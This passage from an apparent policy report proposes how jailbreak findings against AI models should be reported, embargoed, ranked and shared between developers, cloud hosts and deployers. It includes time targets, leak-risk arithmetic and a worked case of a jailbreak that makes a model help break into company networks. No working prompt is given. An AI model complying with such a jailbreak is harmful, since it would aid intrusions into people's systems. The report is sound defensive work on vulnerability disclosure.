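|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent clearinghouse | Researchers and users, all year | Common scale, with outside specialists | Affected labs and government bodies, all at once | Limited, with reasonable time to fix | Labs fund the rewards |
| FLARE-AI with CERT/CC | One form, open to anyone | Left to recipients | Those the finder selects | CERT/CC can arrange one | Open-source project |
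| AI-ISAC | Members' incidents and near misses | No common scale yet | Members, possibly with tiered access | Rules still to be written | Possibly membership fees |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws, especially those found with AI | Government confirms and ranks | Agencies, infrastructure companies, open-source projects | Handling rules unclear at launch | Existing federal resources |

Gold Eagle could in principle accept jailbreak reports as well. Anthropic has promised to join it and to let the government test the safeguards Anthropic builds in response to jailbreaks. But the participants named at launch, which Inside Privacy lists as agencies, infrastructure companies and open-source partners, are better suited to handling software flaws. Fixing a software flaw typically requires thousands of users to install a patch, whereas a few developers have to act first on a jailbreak.

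The proposals would work better together than separately. FLARE-AI could collect the reports, and an independent clearinghouse could grade them and warn developers. Gold Eagle or an AI-ISAC could then tell infrastructure companies what to expect. Cloud hosts would still need direct contact with the clearinghouse. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI has asked the government for something close to this, a real-time hub through which AI companies and cloud providers could share threats and deploy urgent mitigations, according to TechInformed.

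### How widely to send a warning

Every extra recipient could leak the method. Suppose each one has a 1 in 500 chance of leaking it before developers have fixed it. The chance of at least one leak is then about 1% with five recipients and 63% with 500.

In the earlier example, a leaked prompt led to about 73 more harmful requests on the platform of a peer that needed two days to fix the problem. Sending the prompt to 500 deployers would therefore add about 46 harmful requests on average, with almost no benefit, because few deployers could use it. Sending it to five developers would add fewer than one on average, and they need it to retrain their classifiers.

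Attackers exploit flaws for which working code is public. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, reports that an attacker breached a Russian organisation through a flaw in Cisco software after demonstration code for the flaw appeared. This is a good reason for caution, although the order of events doesn't prove that the code made the breach possible.

Deployers are also easy to impersonate, since anyone who pays for access to a model can claim to be building a product. So the clearinghouse should send its instructions through the developers and cloud hosts, which already know their customers. A developer may stall because it doesn't want to tell its customers that a safeguard failed, so the clearinghouse could write the message, set a deadline and ask how many customers received it.

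Access to the method should depend on what a company can do with it. A developer would get the full prompts if it could store them securely and had shown that it could fix its model within days. Others would get only the tested fix. This disadvantages small developers, but the earlier arithmetic suggests that a leak can cancel the benefit of warning a slow company early.

Too much secrecy can also backfire, because a researcher who expects to wait indefinitely has less reason to keep quiet. In November 2026, a researcher published attack code during a dispute with N-able, which sells software for managing other companies' computers remotely. N-able issued a hurried fix and briefly cut off access to its platform, according to Jones (2026), in *N-able issues hotfix after researcher dumps PoCs in disclosure spat*.

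An embargo should therefore have a fixed end date, so that a slow developer can't extend it by doing nothing. When it ends, the finder should be free to publish a general description and take credit. The full prompt should stay confidential if it helps with weapons, because variants may still work after the fix. The embargo should never prevent the clearinghouse from warning another company that can act.

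### Time targets

The targets below are proposals, and nobody has tested them on AI companies. The clock starts when a report first reaches the clearinghouse, or when a developer detects a jailbreak on its own. An urgent tier covers the top two severity bands, equally serious biological and chemical findings, and anything already being used to cause harm. A routine tier covers everything else except findings in the lowest band.

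A reasonable rule is that handling the notice should take no more than about a tenth of the head start that an instant warning would give. In the delay model's main example, a warning on day 5 gave Birch a nine-day head start. A tenth of that is about 22 hours, so the urgent limit is 24 hours. Outbreak practice supports this limit, since both the IHR and the 7-1-7 target allow one day for notification.

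Routine findings can wait longer. Suppose a jailbreak is in steady, low-level use that nobody has noticed. The report arrives on day 30, and Birch would otherwise have noticed on day 90, so the head start is 60 days and a tenth of it is six days. If the clearinghouse sends a batch every Friday of the reports received by Wednesday, a report waits two to nine days, with an average of five and a half.

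Software patching deadlines are a useful comparison for the first mitigation. Trent reports that on 20 November 2026, CISA listed four flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Federal agencies had until 23 November to patch them, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit Critical VMware, Cisco, and Apache Flaws as Espionage Attacks Emerge* (2026). Three days is a tight deadline for an AI developer, which may have to build its own fix, but the first mitigation can be crude, such as a stricter filter setting or a restriction on new accounts.

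The seven-day limit for a tested fix comes from the last part of the 7-1-7 target. It is ambitious, since the Fable 5 repair took up to 18 days.

For routine findings, 14 days is a better limit than 30. In the example above, Birch would have noticed the jailbreak on day 90 and fixed it on day 92. If the notice takes nine days and the fix takes 14, misuse ends on day 53, which avoids about 42% of it. A 30-day fix avoids 25%.

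| Milestone | Urgent tier | Routine tier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the finder | 1 hour | 2 working days | Judgment |
| Quick attempt to reproduce the jailbreak | 8 hours | Before the weekly batch | Must fit inside the notice limit |
| Notice to developers | 24 hours from the report | 9 days from the report | A tenth of the head start |
| Indicators or instructions to deployers | 24 hours from the report | With the tested fix | Useful only if they can act before the fix |
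| First mitigation | 3 days from the notice | None required | CISA's deadline for exploited flaws |
| Tested fix | 7 days from the notice | 14 days from the notice | 7-1-7 and the delay model |
| Last recipient has the fix running | 2 days after the tested fix | 7 days after the tested fix | Judgment |
| Public description | 30 days from the report | 90 days from the report | Three times the limit for the last recipient |

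### One jailbreak from first report to last recipient

At 9 am on a Monday, a researcher sends the clearinghouse a jailbreak that gets Alder's model to help break into company networks. The analyst on duty replies by 10 am and asks which model version the researcher used. By 2 pm, the analyst has reproduced the jailbreak in 6 of 20 attempts on Alder's model and 2 of 20 on Birch's. Alder rates the finding as medium and the researcher rates it as high. The higher rating determines how fast the finding is shared, so it goes into the urgent tier.

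At 5 pm, the clearinghouse sends a provisional notice with the working prompt to every developer that qualifies for full access. Cloud hosts receive a description of the request pattern to search for. Alder and Birch forward an instruction to customers whose products can run code, telling them to restrict that feature to established accounts and keep their logs. The tutoring company has the message by 8 am on Tuesday, an hour before the deadline.

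On Wednesday, Birch switches on a stricter filter setting that also blocks some innocent requests. Alder does the same and searches its records for other people who have used the jailbreak. By the following Monday, both companies have retrained their classifiers. The clearinghouse tries new variants of the prompt, finds that few of them work, and tells both companies to turn off the stricter setting.

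That afternoon, it sends a tested filter to a small developer without a classifier of its own and to a company that hosts an open-weight model. The hosting company finishes last, on Wednesday, nine days after the first report. Three weeks later, the researcher publishes a general description.

In this example, everyone finished within the limits. Suppose instead that misuse on Birch's platform began five days before the report, and that the clearinghouse and Birch used all the time the limits allow. Birch's first mitigation would then come on day 9. If it stopped the misuse completely, it would prevent about 82% of misuse that doubles every three days and 44% of the risk of a grave act. An instant notice and a two-day fix would raise those figures to 90% and 56%. The limits therefore give up some protection to leave time for a quick check and keep the workload realistic.

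They would be far too slow for misuse that doubles within hours, so if there are signs of automated spread, the analyst should be able to send a notice immediately, without first reproducing the jailbreak.

Keeping one analyst on duty at all hours takes at least five people, because a week has 168 hours and a person works about 40. The clearinghouse would also need specialists on call for biology and chemistry. This staffing is a modest expense for the leading developers, but it needs steady funding because a service with a 24-hour limit must also run at weekends.

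### What to publish

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have the clearinghouse publish how often people find jailbreaks, how severe they are and how long each model takes to fix. Outsiders need a few more figures to judge whether the system works:

- the median and worst time for each milestone, separately for each tier, with the number of cases
- the time to a tested fix for each developer, including cases that are still open
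- the number of notices that turned out to be false alarms, and of real jailbreaks that the clearinghouse wrongly dismissed
- the share of recipients that already knew about the jailbreak
- the share of affected deployers that received an instruction on time

The worst case matters because the median may not reflect it. If nine warnings reach Birch in 12 hours and the tenth takes 40 days, the median is still 12 hours. After the embargo ends, the clearinghouse should explain each urgent case that missed a limit.

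Leaving out findings that are still open would make slow developers look faster than they are. Suppose a developer has received ten findings. It fixed six of them in 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9 days, and the other four have been open for more than a month. The median is five days for the six fixed findings, but eight days for all ten.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on the tier. In the urgent tier, a rate near zero would probably mean that the clearinghouse was spending too long checking reports before warning anyone. In the routine tier, where the analyst has time to reproduce each jailbreak, frequent false alarms would be a sign of poor work. Any count of wrongly dismissed jailbreaks will be incomplete because some will never come to light, but an outside auditor could retest a sample of rejected reports.

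The share of recipients that already knew about a jailbreak is the best available measure of whether the warnings give anyone a head start. If most developers had already found most of the jailbreaks, the system would add little, however quickly it ran. A developer might claim to have known about a jailbreak to save face, so the clearinghouse should count only those that can show a dated record of it.
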